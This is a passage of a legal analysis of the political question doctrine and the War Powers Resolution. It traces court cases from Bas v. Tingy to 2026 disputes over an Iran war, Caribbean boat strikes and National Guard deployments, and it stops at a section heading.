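In 2012 the Supreme Court made clear that a dispute does not become a political question just because it involves a sensitive foreign policy issue. Menachem Zivotofsky was an American citizen born in Jerusalem. A 2002 statute required the State Department to record "Israel" as the place of birth of any such citizen who asked. The United States had for decades taken no position on which state Jerusalem belonged to, so the department refused and wrote only "Jerusalem" in the boy's passport. His parents sued.

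The lower courts dismissed the case as a political question. The Supreme Court reversed, eight to one, in *Zivotofsky v. Clinton*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the boy was asking judges to enforce a statute, not to decide the status of Jerusalem. The government argued that the statute unconstitutionally invaded the President's powers, and courts regularly decide that sort of question. Roberts discussed only the first two *Baker* factors and found that neither applied.

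Howe (2019), in *Congress's War Powers and the Political Question Doctrine After Smith v. Obama*, reads the decision as substantially narrowing the doctrine, since a court can now decline a case only if it finds that the Constitution assigns the issue to another branch or that no manageable standard exists for deciding it. Others are less sure, because the majority did not expressly abolish the prudential factors and two justices wrote separately to say that those factors still mattered.

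After the boy won the right to a ruling, he lost the case. In 2015 the Court held that only the President has the power to recognize foreign states and their borders, and that the passport statute was therefore unconstitutional. The executive had fought for years to keep the case out of court, but it got a binding decision in its favor. That decision left later officials with much less to guess about than the dismissal in *Goldwater* did.

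### Unwise acts and unauthorized acts

Someone who disliked Carter's decision on Taiwan could argue that he had the power to make it but was wrong to abandon an ally. They could instead argue that he had no power to make it without the consent of the Senate or Congress.

Howe argues that the political-question doctrine should cover only complaints that a policy was unwise. Judges should not review those, but whether an official had legal authority to act is an ordinary legal question, even in foreign affairs. If the doctrine covered questions of authority too, a President could rely on a vague statute or the title of Commander in Chief, and Congress's powers would depend on the President's willingness to respect them. This view has good precedent. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike from cutting off military supplies. In *Youngstown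 Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that he lacked the power to do so, without considering whether the seizure was a good idea.

A later case made the same distinction while ruling for the government. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to al-Qaeda. The owners denied the link and sued. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed their claims because judging them would have meant deciding whether the strike was justified. But the court distinguished such claims from purely legal ones about whether the government had authority to act. In its view, whether the political question doctrine applies depends on the question the plaintiff raises about the government's conduct rather than the type of conduct.

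The reply is that courts cannot always separate the two questions, because many legal powers depend on a judgment of need. The trial judge in *Smith v. Obama* (2016) took this view of the campaign against the Islamic State. In 2001 Congress had authorized "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. The government argued that this covered the Islamic State, which had grown out of al-Qaeda. An Army captain sued, saying that it did not. The judge held that the captain lacked standing, and that the court could not decide whether the statute covered the group without deciding whether fighting it was necessary and appropriate, which was for the political branches. The appeals court later vacated the ruling because the case had become moot, without addressing this reasoning.

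Howe thinks the judge was wrong, and the criticism is persuasive in this case. Deciding whom Congress allowed the military to fight means interpreting a statute, and the Supreme Court answered a similar question as early as 1800. A judge can find that a statute covers a group without deciding whether bombing that group is wise. Authority and judgment are harder to separate when a statute lets the President act whenever the President finds an emergency, because a claim that there was no emergency challenges both.

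*Nixon v. United States* poses a different problem for Howe's proposal. Walter Nixon argued that the Senate had no power to remove him without a proper trial, not that it had been unwise to convict him, and the Court still left the question to the Senate. When the Constitution makes another institution the judge of its own authority, complaints that it lacked power can also be political questions.

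Even then, courts keep some control. Fallon argues that the power to decide a question includes the power to decide it wrongly, but only within bounds. If the Senate sentenced an impeached official to hard labor, which the Constitution expressly rules out, Fallon expects that a court could hold the sentence unconstitutional. The Supreme Court enforced a similar limit in *Coyle v. Smith* (1911). It had treated Congress's duty to guarantee each state a republican form of government as a matter for Congress. But when Congress admitted Oklahoma on condition that the state not move its capital for some years, the Court held that the condition exceeded what the duty allowed.

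On this account, courts leave some of another branch's mistakes uncorrected but still enforce an outer limit on its power. A dismissal could then be weak evidence that the act was not outrageous, but it is no evidence that the act was right. Fallon concedes that simple error shades gradually into excess of power.

### What judges did before 1962

Grove argues that judges and scholars are mostly wrong about the history of the political question doctrine, which they often trace to Chief Justice Marshall's remarks about political acts in *Marbury v. Madison*. Nineteenth-century courts used the term "political questions" for certain factual questions, such as which government controlled a territory. They accepted the answer that Congress or the executive had given and still decided the case.

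In *Williams v. Suffolk Insurance Co.* (1839), the Supreme Court considered whether an insurer had to pay for a ship seized at the Falkland Islands. That depended in part on whether the islands belonged to Buenos Aires, and the American executive had said that they did not. The Court accepted that position as conclusive, "whether the executive be right or wrong", and decided the rest of the case instead of dismissing the suit for raising a political question.

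Grove finds that courts, by contrast, generally decided constitutional claims on the merits, apart from some remarks in an 1849 case about rival governments in Rhode Island. The Supreme Court first dismissed a constitutional claim as a political question in 1912, under the clause on republican government. Between the 1930s and the 1950s, law professors who wanted a more restrained judiciary turned that exception into a general doctrine in their textbooks and articles, before the Court had adopted one.

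In Grove's view, *Baker* then created the modern doctrine in a way that increased the Court's power. Brennan wrote that the Court itself decides whether the Constitution commits a matter to another branch. The Court used this power in *Powell v. McCormack* (1969), after the House of Representatives refused to seat Adam Clayton Powell, a New York congressman accused of misusing public funds. The Constitution makes each chamber the judge of its members' qualifications, which looks like a clear textual commitment, but the Court decided the case anyway and held that the House had no power to exclude him. Gentithes (2026) similarly argues that the present Court has turned doctrines of restraint into ways of intervening in political disputes.

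Bradley sees more continuity. The old cases involved law as well as fact, because which state owns an island depends partly on international law. Courts already let the executive settle such mixed questions, and they still do. In 2019, when a man facing extradition from the United States to Colombia argued that the treaty between the two countries had lapsed, an appeals court held that the executive decides that question. The two accounts are largely compatible, since Grove writes mainly about constitutional claims in the Supreme Court and Bradley about international law in all federal courts.

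The older practice matters for judging legality because a court that accepts the executive's answer to one question and then rules on the merits relies on a premise supplied by a party to the dispute. A reader who sees only the result could easily think the judges had decided that question themselves.

### Hundreds of dismissals in the lower courts

In the sixty years after *Baker*, lower federal courts dismissed hundreds of cases under the political question doctrine, according to Bradley and Posner's *The Real Political Question Doctrine* (2023), the first systematic count of those decisions. Supreme Court majorities dismissed only three, so the doctrine looks nearly dead to anyone who studies only that Court. Most of the lower-court decisions involved no constitutional claim, and they were concentrated in foreign affairs.

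Some of these questions arise in lawsuits that involve no dispute between Congress and the President. In 2000 an appeals court in New York refused to hear landlords' claims that the states that emerged from Yugoslavia should pay the rent owed by Yugoslavia's consulate. It held that the executive first had to determine how those states would share the old country's obligations. In 2005 the appeals court in Washington refused to hear claims against Japan by women its army had forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. The executive had said that a ruling would harm relations with Japan and its neighbors, and the court would have had to choose between conflicting readings of treaties among Asian governments.

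Bradley and Posner attribute the gap to the courts' different positions. The Supreme Court can decline to hear an awkward case, while a trial judge must act on every complaint. Lower courts also have less authority in a confrontation with the executive, and the Supreme Court seems content to let them avoid such confrontations. As a result, lower courts dismiss some cases that the Supreme Court would probably decide if it took them.

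They also argue that, contrary to common belief, most political-question dismissals do not close an issue for good. In their view, judges are usually declining to rule only until the law becomes clearer, and Congress can usually clarify it by passing a statute. *Zivotofsky* supports them, since a statute helped persuade the Court to hear the case. But this is less reassuring when the disputed act is the President's own, because the President can veto the statute that would clarify the law.

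### When a ruling might do harm

Under *Baker*'s fifth factor, the unusual need to stick to a political decision already made, judges consider the consequences of ruling before they look at the merits. Brennan's examples included official decisions on when a war had ended, since many people may need one settled date. Lower courts have used the factor more broadly. In 2001 unions and others argued that the North American Free Trade Agreement was invalid because two-thirds of the Senate had never approved it as a treaty. The government argued that ordinary majorities in both chambers were enough. The appeals court in Atlanta dismissed the case, partly because striking down the agreement could have destabilized trade and diplomacy across the continent.

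Robert Dohrman, a law student at the University of Chicago, bases an argument about war on this factor in *The Power to (Not) Decide* (*Harvard Journal on Legislation*, January 2026). Courts have usually dismissed war-powers suits on the ground that "war" and "hostilities" are too vague to apply, so reformers in Congress have proposed defining the terms. Dohrman argues that better definitions would not be enough, because the danger comes after the judge has found a violation.

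Suppose that a soldier has standing, the legal standard is clear, and a President has kept troops in combat for months without a vote. Dohrman works through what the court could do:

- It could order the troops home. A rushed withdrawal under fire could cost lives, and the enemy would not be bound by the order.
- It could forbid only the sending of new troops, which would leave those already fighting without replacements.
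- It could merely declare the operation unlawful. Soldiers must obey lawful orders only, so some might refuse to fight and endanger the rest, while others might obey and face prosecution later.
- It could intervene only in safer cases, such as bombing from a distance. Presidents would then have a reason to escalate quickly past the point at which judges stop intervening.

Dohrman concludes that in each case judges would be risking lives without being equipped to assess the danger. The President might also ignore their rulings, which would damage the courts. Even a ruling for the President could set the courts against Congress if Congress later objected. Dohrman therefore thinks judges should dismiss such suits, however clear the law is.

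The argument is strongest against an order to withdraw troops in the middle of a battle. It is weaker against a bare declaration, where it depends on a series of guesses about how soldiers would react, and Dohrman admits that the risk of later prosecution is speculative. The point about incentives can also support review. A President who expects review of small operations may prefer large ones, but one who expects no review has nothing to fear from the courts whatever the size of the operation. It is also doubtful that the Supreme Court would accept a dismissal on this ground alone, since *Zivotofsky* did not discuss the fifth factor.

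Dohrman wants courts to be able to hear the suits eventually. He proposes that Congress write the remedy into the War Powers Resolution, the 1973 statute that requires a President to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. Judges would then apply a consequence that elected politicians had already chosen, and would not have to weigh the military risks. Congress would still have to decide whether an operation that a court finds unlawful must stop at once or may continue for a time.

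## Why do courts almost never rule on whether a war is lawful?

In 1973 Congress put a time limit on wars it has not authorized. Plaintiffs have sued several times to enforce the limit, but as of May 2026 judges had dismissed every suit without reaching the merits (Anderson 2026, *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*). The judges' reasons varied from war to war, and a plaintiff who got past one barrier usually met another.

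### Who may start a war

The Constitution gives Congress the power to "declare War" and makes the President Commander in Chief. An early draft let Congress "make" war. At the 1787 convention, James Madison and Elbridge Gerry proposed changing "make" to "declare" so that the President could repel sudden attacks. Congress has declared war in five conflicts, most recently the Second World War. It has authorized others by ordinary statute, as it did after the September 11 attacks, and lawyers generally accept a statute instead of a formal declaration.

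The dispute is about force that a President uses without authorization from Congress. On a strict reading of the Declare War Clause, a President may act alone only to meet an attack. Lawyers for administrations of both parties argue that a President may also use force abroad when it serves important national interests, provided the fighting will not be so long, large and dangerous that it amounts to a "war" (Anderson, 2026, *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*). They rely heavily on history, because Presidents have ordered military action many times without a vote and Congress has seldom pushed back. Scholars question both the history and the idea that Congress agreed by keeping quiet. Dismissals help the executive because the next administration can cite each operation that no court has judged as another example.

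### The 60-day clock

The War Powers Resolution became law in November 1973, when Congress overrode President Richard Nixon's veto. Its main provisions work in this order:

1. The President must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent.
2. Sixty days after the report, or after the date it was due if that came earlier, the President must stop using those forces unless Congress has authorized the operation. The President can take up to 30 more days if the troops need them to withdraw safely.
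3. Congress can order the forces home at any time by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and the President does not sign.

The time limit takes effect without a vote, so a war should end if Congress does nothing. The power to order forces home by concurrent resolution is legally doubtful, because such a resolution never goes to the President. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change anyone's legal duties that way. Most lawyers think the same reasoning invalidates the power to order forces home, though no court has decided that. Congress responded by creating a fast Senate procedure for joint resolutions, which would have the force of law but which a President can veto.

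Congress did not define "hostilities". The House committee that drafted the resolution wrote that the word covered "a state of confrontation in which no shots have been fired" if there was a clear danger of armed conflict. In 1975 the State Department defined it more narrowly, requiring American units to be "actively engaged in exchanges of fire". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* describes how later administrations used the narrower definition. When the bombing of Libya passed 60 days in 2011, the Obama administration argued that it no longer involved hostilities, because American forces were supporting NATO allies, had no troops on the ground and faced little danger.

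Other administrations treated one conflict as several. American and Iranian forces fought repeatedly in the Persian Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The Reagan administration reported each clash separately and sometimes told Congress that it considered the matter closed, so none reached the 60-day limit. The Biden administration relied on the same theory for air strikes on Iranian-backed militias in Iraq and Syria.

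### Wars that judges did rule on

The Supreme Court used to decide such questions. From 1798 to 1800, the United States fought an undeclared naval war with France under a series of limited statutes. *Bas v. Tingy* (1800) concerned how large a reward a shipowner owed the American crew that had recaptured his ship. The reward was larger if France was an "enemy", and the justices held that France was one because Congress had authorized the fighting.

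In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court ruled against the executive. Congress had allowed the navy to seize American ships sailing to French ports, and President John Adams's administration told captains to seize ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little followed the instructions, and the Court made him pay damages because an order from the President could not authorize a seizure that the statute did not cover.

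In April 1861, while Congress was in recess, President Abraham Lincoln proclaimed a blockade of the Confederate states. Owners of captured ships argued that the seizures were illegal because Congress had not declared war. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court rejected the argument five to four. The majority held that a President must meet force with force without waiting for Congress, and that judges had to accept Lincoln's view that the rebellion was large enough to call for a blockade. The dissenters thought that only Congress could create a state of war, and that the early seizures were therefore unlawful.

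Property depended on the answer in all three cases. In the *Prize Cases*, the government itself needed a ruling, because the navy could not lawfully sell a captured merchant ship until a court approved the capture. Modern Presidents seldom need a judge's approval for anything they do in a war.

### Soldiers and legislators against the Vietnam War

During the Vietnam War, courts accepted that soldiers facing deployment had standing, but disagreed about how far they could review the war's legality. In *Luftig v. McNamara* (1967), the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a private's challenge as plainly a political question. In *Orlando v. Laird* (1971), the appeals court in New York held that judges could ask whether Congress had taken part in the war, and found that it had, by paying for the fighting and extending the draft. The court left whether Congress should have formally declared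 war as a political question. The decision comes close to a ruling on the merits in the government's favor.

In *Mitchell v. Laird* (1973), a suit by thirteen members of the House, the Washington court refused to treat appropriations as authorization for the war. The judges wrote that a legislator might vote for money only to avoid abandoning troops already in the field. They still dismissed the case because Nixon had inherited the war and they thought judges could not assess whether he was really trying to end it. Later that year, Congress took the same view of appropriations in the War Powers Resolution, under which funding a war does not authorize it unless the funding law specifically states that it does.

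In July 1973 one trial judge, Orrin Judd in Brooklyn, did order a halt to the bombing of Cambodia, holding that Congress had never authorized it. Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several Air Force officers had sued. The appeals court suspended Judd's order. On August 4 Justice William O. Douglas reinstated it, comparing the case to a death-penalty appeal because people would die if the courts waited. Within hours Justice Thurgood Marshall consulted the other justices and suspended it again. The appeals court then reversed Judd on political-question grounds, and the bombing continued until August 15, the date Congress had set for cutting off the money.

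### From El Salvador to the Islamic State

The War Powers Resolution gave later plaintiffs a statute to rely on, but courts still dismissed their cases without ruling on the merits, on grounds that kept changing.

| Case | Military action | Who sued | Main ground for dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Crockett v. Reagan* (1982) | Advisers in El Salvador | 29 members of Congress | Political question |
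| *Lowry v. Reagan* (1987) | Escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf | 110 House members | Political question; a dispute among legislators |
| *Dellums v. Bush* (1990) | Planned attack on Iraqi forces | 54 members of Congress | Ripeness |
| *Ange v. Bush* (1990) | The same | A sergeant | Political question |
| *Campbell v. Clinton* (2000) | Bombing of Yugoslavia | House members | Standing |
| *Doe v. Bush* (2003) | Planned invasion of Iraq | Soldiers, parents and House members | Ripeness |
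| *Kucinich v. Obama* (2011) | Bombing of Libya | Ten House members | Standing |
| *Smith v. Obama* (2016) | Campaign against the Islamic State | An Army captain | Standing and political question |

On the same day in December 1990, two judges on the federal trial court in Washington declined to decide whether President George H. W. Bush could attack in the Gulf without a vote of Congress. Bush had sent more than 200,000 troops there, and his lawyers argued that courts could not stop him. Judge Harold Greene, hearing a suit by members of Congress, rejected the argument that the case raised a political question. If a President could simply say that a vast offensive was not a "war", he wrote, Congress's power to declare war would be "at the mercy of a semantic decision by the Executive". But he found the suit unripe because a majority of Congress had not objected and Bush had not yet committed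 himself to an attack. Judge Royce Lamberth held that Sergeant Michael Ange, who had orders to deploy, could show a personal injury, but dismissed his case as a political question. Congress authorized the war the following month.

A lawsuit over a war can come too early or too late for a court to rule. On March 13, 2003, the appeals court in Boston found in *Doe* that it was too early to rule because diplomacy might still succeed. The invasion began a week later. Plaintiffs who wait until the fighting starts can run out of time. The bombing of Yugoslavia lasted 78 days, well past the 60-day limit, but had been over for months when the appeals court decided *Campbell*. Captain Nathan Smith's appeal became moot when he left the Army.

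The three judges in *Campbell* agreed that the House members could not sue under *Raines v. Byrd*, because Congress could have forbidden the bombing or refused to pay for it. They disagreed about whether anyone else could. Judge Laurence Silberman thought no plaintiff could succeed, because courts have no standard for what counts as a war. Judge David Tatel answered that courts since *Bas v. Tingy* had been deciding whether the country was at war. Tatel has the stronger historical argument, though the old cases usually began with a statute or a capture rather than a request to end the fighting.

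Smith lost on standing partly because of the injury he claimed. He said the government was making him choose between his orders and his oath to the Constitution. He liked his job and did not claim to fear being killed. The judge called the Vietnam-era decisions that let endangered soldiers sue "logical and persuasive", so a soldier who sued over the danger to his life might have standing.

### Suits over a single strike

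People on the receiving end of American force have also failed to get rulings, as the owners of the Sudanese factory did in *El-Shifa*.

In 2010 Nasser al-Aulaqi sued to stop the government from killing his son Anwar, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist in Yemen whom officials had reportedly put on a list of targets. The government argued that the father had no right to bring his son's claim and that judges could not review military targeting decisions. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Obama*, Judge John Bates accepted both arguments and dismissed the case. He was uneasy about the result and asked why the government needs a judge's approval to wiretap a citizen abroad but not to kill one. An American drone killed Anwar al-Aulaqi in September 2011. Another strike two weeks later killed Anwar's 16-year-old son, whom the government said it had not targeted.

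The family sued again, this time for damages. In *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014), Judge Rosemary Collyer held that the case did not raise a political question, because the Constitution protects a citizen's life even in wartime. But she dismissed the suit because no law gave the family a right to damages from the officials responsible.

### The war with Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Congress had not voted to authorize the war. President Trump reported the attack to Congress on March 2, so the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit fell on May 1. A ceasefire took effect on April 7. On April 13 the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. Six days later it fired on an Iranian ship to disable it, and Marines seized the vessel.

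On May 1 Trump wrote to Congress that there had been no exchange of fire since April 7 and that the hostilities "have terminated". The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told a hearing that the 60-day clock "pauses or stops" during a ceasefire, according to PBS's *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply*. The administration said the navy's later mission to protect merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz was defensive and separate from the bombing. Trump also told reporters that requiring him to seek approval after 60 days would be "totally unconstitutional", but he did not make that argument in the letter.

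The administration's position has some support. The law requires a President to stop using force but does not specify how long fighting must pause before hostilities count as over. Presidents of both parties have counted days this way, and the executive has long held that the limit does not apply to ships that only return fire. Anderson thinks Trump stretched these precedents, because earlier Presidents mostly used the argument for clashes that could pass as separate and did not expect more fighting. Trump kept threatening to resume the attack.

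Critics also note that the statute covers imminent hostilities as well as actual ones. In a 1975 letter, the State Department, which did not favor a broad reading, still counted any "serious risk from hostile fire" as imminent hostilities. Just Security cites the *Prize Cases* for the rule that a blockade is an act of war, and notes that Trump told an audience "We're in a war" on the day he sent his letter. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on May 5 that Iran had attacked American forces more than ten times since the ceasefire. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reported that on June 3 federal inspectors opened a review that the law requires for long operations, while officials still maintained that hostilities had ended. The inspectors were not ruling on the War Powers Resolution.

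Trump and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding on June 17, but it did not hold. On July 10 Trump notified Congress that hostilities had resumed three days earlier because Iran had attacked merchant ships in the strait. His administration saw the letter as opening a new 60-day window (Zengerle, 2026, *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*), reasoning that Iran's breach had created a new conflict (Berkemeyer, *Trump Restarts War Powers Clock With New Iran Campaign*). Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, replied that the claim to 60 more days "has no foundation in law" (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026, *Sen. Schiff Files New War Powers Resolution After Collapse of U.S.-Iran Ceasefire*).

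A long enough pause must count as ending a conflict, or a President who struck a country once could never again respond to it without a vote. But if any ceasefire will do, a President can fight for 59 days, stop, and start again. The three-month gap between the April ceasefire and the July strikes helps the administration's case, although the blockade continued and the two sides shot at each other during much of that time. Even if the July strikes started a new 60-day clock, as the administration counts it, that clock ran out in early September. By then the two sides had exchanged fire again, on August 31, after a month's lull, and the blockade was still in place.

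### How Congress voted

Opponents of the war in Congress repeatedly lost votes in the spring. A House resolution failed by 213 votes to 214 on April 16, and a Senate one by 47 to 50 on April 30. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, switched sides in the Senate vote. She said that continuing past the 60-day limit would be unlawful, so the limit influenced at least one vote without a judge's involvement.

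On June 3 the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution by Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat. It directed the President to remove American forces from hostilities with Iran, except those needed to defend the United States or an ally from imminent attack. The Senate adopted it on June 23 by 50 to 48, with four Republicans in favor and two others absent (Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026)). It was the first concurrent resolution under the 1973 law to pass both chambers.

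The White House said that the resolution had "no significance" (ABC News, *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026)). Under *Chadha*, it very likely did not bind Trump, though Meeks thinks it did. Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican who opposes the war, pointed out that the Supreme Court did not consider the War Powers Resolution in *Chadha* and that no court has struck the provision down (DeCamp, *Rep. Massie Joins Democrats in Attempt To Sue White House* (2026)).

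A resolution can affect a legal argument without being law. Executive-branch lawyers infer from Congress's silence that it accepts presidential wars, but after June 23 Congress was no longer silent about this one. Anderson also relies on Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel seizure case, *Youngstown*, which courts still use. Jackson thought a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when the President defies Congress's "expressed or implied will". The vote also bears on whether a court would hear a case, because Justice Lewis Powell looked for this kind of stand by Congress in *Goldwater*, and the legislators in *Dellums* lacked one.

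If Congress votes money for the war, the government could answer that the funding authorizes it. The Pentagon was asking for about $80 billion when the Senate acted (Associated Press' *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026)). Under the 1973 law, funding is not authorization, but the executive has argued that one Congress cannot bind a later one in this way. If the fighting in July was a new conflict, the government could also argue that the June resolution applied only to the earlier one.

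The House passed another concurrent resolution in July, but the Senate rejected it 50 to 49 on September 24, largely along party lines (Zengerle (2026), *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers*). Four Republicans supported it, including Thom Tillis, who had not voted for the June measure (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure falls short in Senate, despite new GOP support*). Passing it would not have forced Trump to stop, for the same reason as in June. The defeat did not repeal the June resolution, but it makes Congress's opposition look less settled, and a judge looking for a clear confrontation could hold that against a plaintiff.

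### Who could sue over Iran

On the day of the Senate's vote, the National Iranian American Council Action, an advocacy group, asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional. *Congress Failed Again to Stop Trump's Iran War* (Hurowitz, 2026) describes the suit, which was brought on behalf of Iranian Americans and rests on the Declare War Clause. The members' opposition to the war is only a generalized grievance, which is not enough for standing. A member with family in a city under bombardment has a more personal fear, but the government can answer that the relatives are in danger, not the member. A claim under the 60-day limit might be more likely to survive the political-question doctrine, because it would rest on a statute, as the claim in *Zivotofsky* did.

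Lawyers who discussed possible plaintiffs at a Brookings session for congressional staff in May agreed that service members had the strongest case (Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution*). But the military can make a soldier's case moot by reassigning them. Today's soldiers are also volunteers, many with careers to protect, while many who sued over Vietnam were conscripts.

States might sue over financial losses. Anderson suggests that California and Virginia, which have many service members, may have to refund tuition at their public universities to students whom the military calls up. The Supreme Court has accepted comparable financial injuries to state institutions in other cases. The lawyers at the Brookings session thought employers of deployed reservists had the weakest claim and individual members of Congress almost certainly had none.

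The blockade could bring back the oldest kind of plaintiff, the owner of a captured ship. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, said at the same session that a new version of the *Prize Cases* could arise if the government seized Iranian ships and asked a court to approve the captures, or held sailors where American courts have jurisdiction. The government had so far avoided both. Marines took a ship in April, and its sailors went home through Pakistan two weeks later.

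If a court did agree to hear a case, the May 1 letter would help the plaintiff. Presidents usually avoid admitting that hostilities have begun, but Trump wrote that they began on February 28. Tess Bridgeman, a former deputy legal adviser to the National Security Council, argued at the Brookings session that a court could accept this without having to define "hostilities". The court would still have to decide whether those hostilities had ended and whether Congress can constitutionally impose the limit. The Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress can.

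A chamber of Congress might also sue. In July Meeks and Representative John Larson introduced a resolution that would require the House to sue Trump (Office of Rep. John Larson's *Larson, Meeks File Resolution to Enforce War Powers Resolution in Court* (2026)). Speaker Mike Johnson, who would have had to bring the suit, opposed the June measure. The House elected in November 2026 takes office in January 2027 and could authorize a suit, though whether a chamber can sue a President is unsettled. A House that had voted against the war would at least avoid the objection on which the members lost in *Dellums*.

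### The boat strikes

On September 2, 2025, the American military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean that Trump said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. It was the first of many such strikes there and in the eastern Pacific. The administration says the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels it has designated as terrorist organizations, and may therefore kill their members as enemy fighters. Many specialists in the law of war reply that selling drugs is a crime, not an armed attack, and that a government must arrest suspected smugglers.

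Congress did not authorize the strikes, and the 60-day limit passed in early November. An unnamed senior official told the *Washington Post* that the limit did not apply because the War Powers Resolution is about placing American troops "in harm's way". Drones launched from ships carried out most of the strikes, and the crews of the boats could not reach those ships. The Obama administration made a similar argument about Libya. Just Security objects that Trump had reported the first strike to Congress under the same law, and that the only plausible reason to report it was that it involved hostilities. The argument also has the odd result that the less able the other side is to shoot back, the longer a President may go on killing without a vote.

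A strike on a boat on October 14, 2025, killed six people. Trump described everyone aboard as a "narcoterrorist". In January 2026, Chad Joseph's mother, Lenore Burnley, and Rishi Samaroo's sister sued for damages in the federal court in Massachusetts, in *Burnley v. United States*. They say that the two Trinidadian men were among the dead and were travelling home from Venezuela. They rely on the Death on the High Seas Act, a 1920 statute that lets families sue over wrongful deaths in international waters, and on a law that allows foreigners to sue over violations of international law.

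Losing a relative is a clear injury, so the families have a much easier argument on standing than anyone suing over the whole campaign. They also point to a statute that provides for damages, which the al-Aulaqi family could not do. *El-Shifa* is a serious obstacle if the court decides it would have to judge the military's reasons for the strike. But the families are not asking a judge to withdraw forces or direct a campaign, so the dangers Dohrman sees in such orders do not arise. An end to the strikes would not make their case moot either, because they are suing over deaths that have already happened.

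## How do deference, secrecy and procedure leave legality undecided?

The families suing over the boat strike could get past the barriers that stopped most challenges to wars and still lose without any judge deciding independently whether the strike was lawful. The court might accept the administration's view that everyone on the boat was an enemy fighter, or the government might refuse to release the intelligence behind that view. Other challenges to executive acts have failed because no law gave the plaintiffs a right to sue, or because the dispute ended before the judges ruled.

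### The travel ban

In September 2017 President Trump restricted entry to the United States by citizens of eight countries, six of them mostly Muslim. He relied on a statute that lets the President suspend the entry of any group of foreigners whenever he "finds" that letting them in would harm the national interest. Hawaii and several people with relatives abroad sued, arguing that his findings were inadequate and that his real motive was hostility to Muslims, since as a candidate he had called for a "total and complete shutdown" of Muslims entering the country. The government answered that officials had compared how well nearly 200 countries shared information about travellers and had based the list on the results.

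In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court agreed that people separated from their relatives had standing, but it ruled for the government, five to four. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the statute "exudes deference to the President in every clause", and he doubted that judges could demand a fuller explanation than Trump had given. On the religious claim, the majority asked only whether something other than hostility to Muslims could reasonably explain the travel ban, and accepted national security as the explanation. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought the majority had ignored the evidence of what had actually motivated the ban.

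This was a preliminary ruling on the merits, but the majority did not decide why Trump had imposed the ban or whether the country needed it. Even if hostility had been his only motive, the majority's test might well have missed it. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who voted with the majority, added that officials must obey the Constitution even where judges do not examine what they say and do.

### Troops in Los Angeles

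Another statute lets the President take control of a state's National Guard, its part-time military force, if there is an invasion or a rebellion, or if he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". On June 6, 2025, people protesting against immigration arrests in Los Angeles threw concrete at federal officers and rammed the garage gate of a federal building with dumpsters. The next day Trump called up 2,000 members of the California Guard, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth soon added 2,000 more. California sued, and nobody seriously doubted its standing, because it had lost control of its own troops.

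Judge Charles Breyer held that none of the three conditions existed and ordered the government to give the troops back. A week later, in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025), three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order. They rejected the government's argument that courts could not review the President's decision at all. They reasoned that Congress had listed conditions and had not made the President the sole judge of whether they existed.

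They still felt bound by *Martin v. Mott* (1827). Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, had refused to serve in the War of 1812. A court-martial fined him, officials seized his property to pay the fine, and he sued to get it back, arguing that President Madison's call-up was invalid. The Supreme Court held that the President's decision that an emergency existed was conclusive. The appeals judges applied a milder version of this rule. They asked whether Trump's decision was a "colorable" assessment of the facts and the law, meaning one that an honest official could plausibly have made. The violence in Los Angeles met that test.

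Under the test, courts defer to the President's view of the law as well as his view of the facts. When the court declined to rehear *Newsom v. Trump*, Judge Marsha Berzon objected in a statement that the panel had mostly "deferred to the President's own determination of the legality of his actions". In December 2025 Judge Jay Bybee also urged the Ninth Circuit (2025) to rethink the test. He argued from the founding debates that the power to call up a state's militia was closely tied to a constitutional clause on protecting states against domestic violence, under which the state asks for help.

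Judges who applied the test still reached different results. In October 2025 two appeals judges used it to let Trump send troops to Portland, Oregon. They said the trial court had "substituted its own determination of the relevant facts and circumstances", according to WBHM's *9th Circuit rules that National Guard can deploy to Portland*. Judge Susan Graber dissented, seeing no justification for the deployment, and the full court later vacated the decision. Breyer acknowledged in his December 2025 order for the Northern District of California that he had to apply the deferential test, but he ruled against the government again.

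On October 23, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel also ruled against the government. According to a release from the California governor's office, *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal* (2026), the panel held that the administration's claim of a rebellion in Los Angeles was not even a colorable assessment. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomed the panel's narrow definition of "rebellion" and its view that Presidents should get only limited deference in such cases.

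### "Regular forces" and "invasion"

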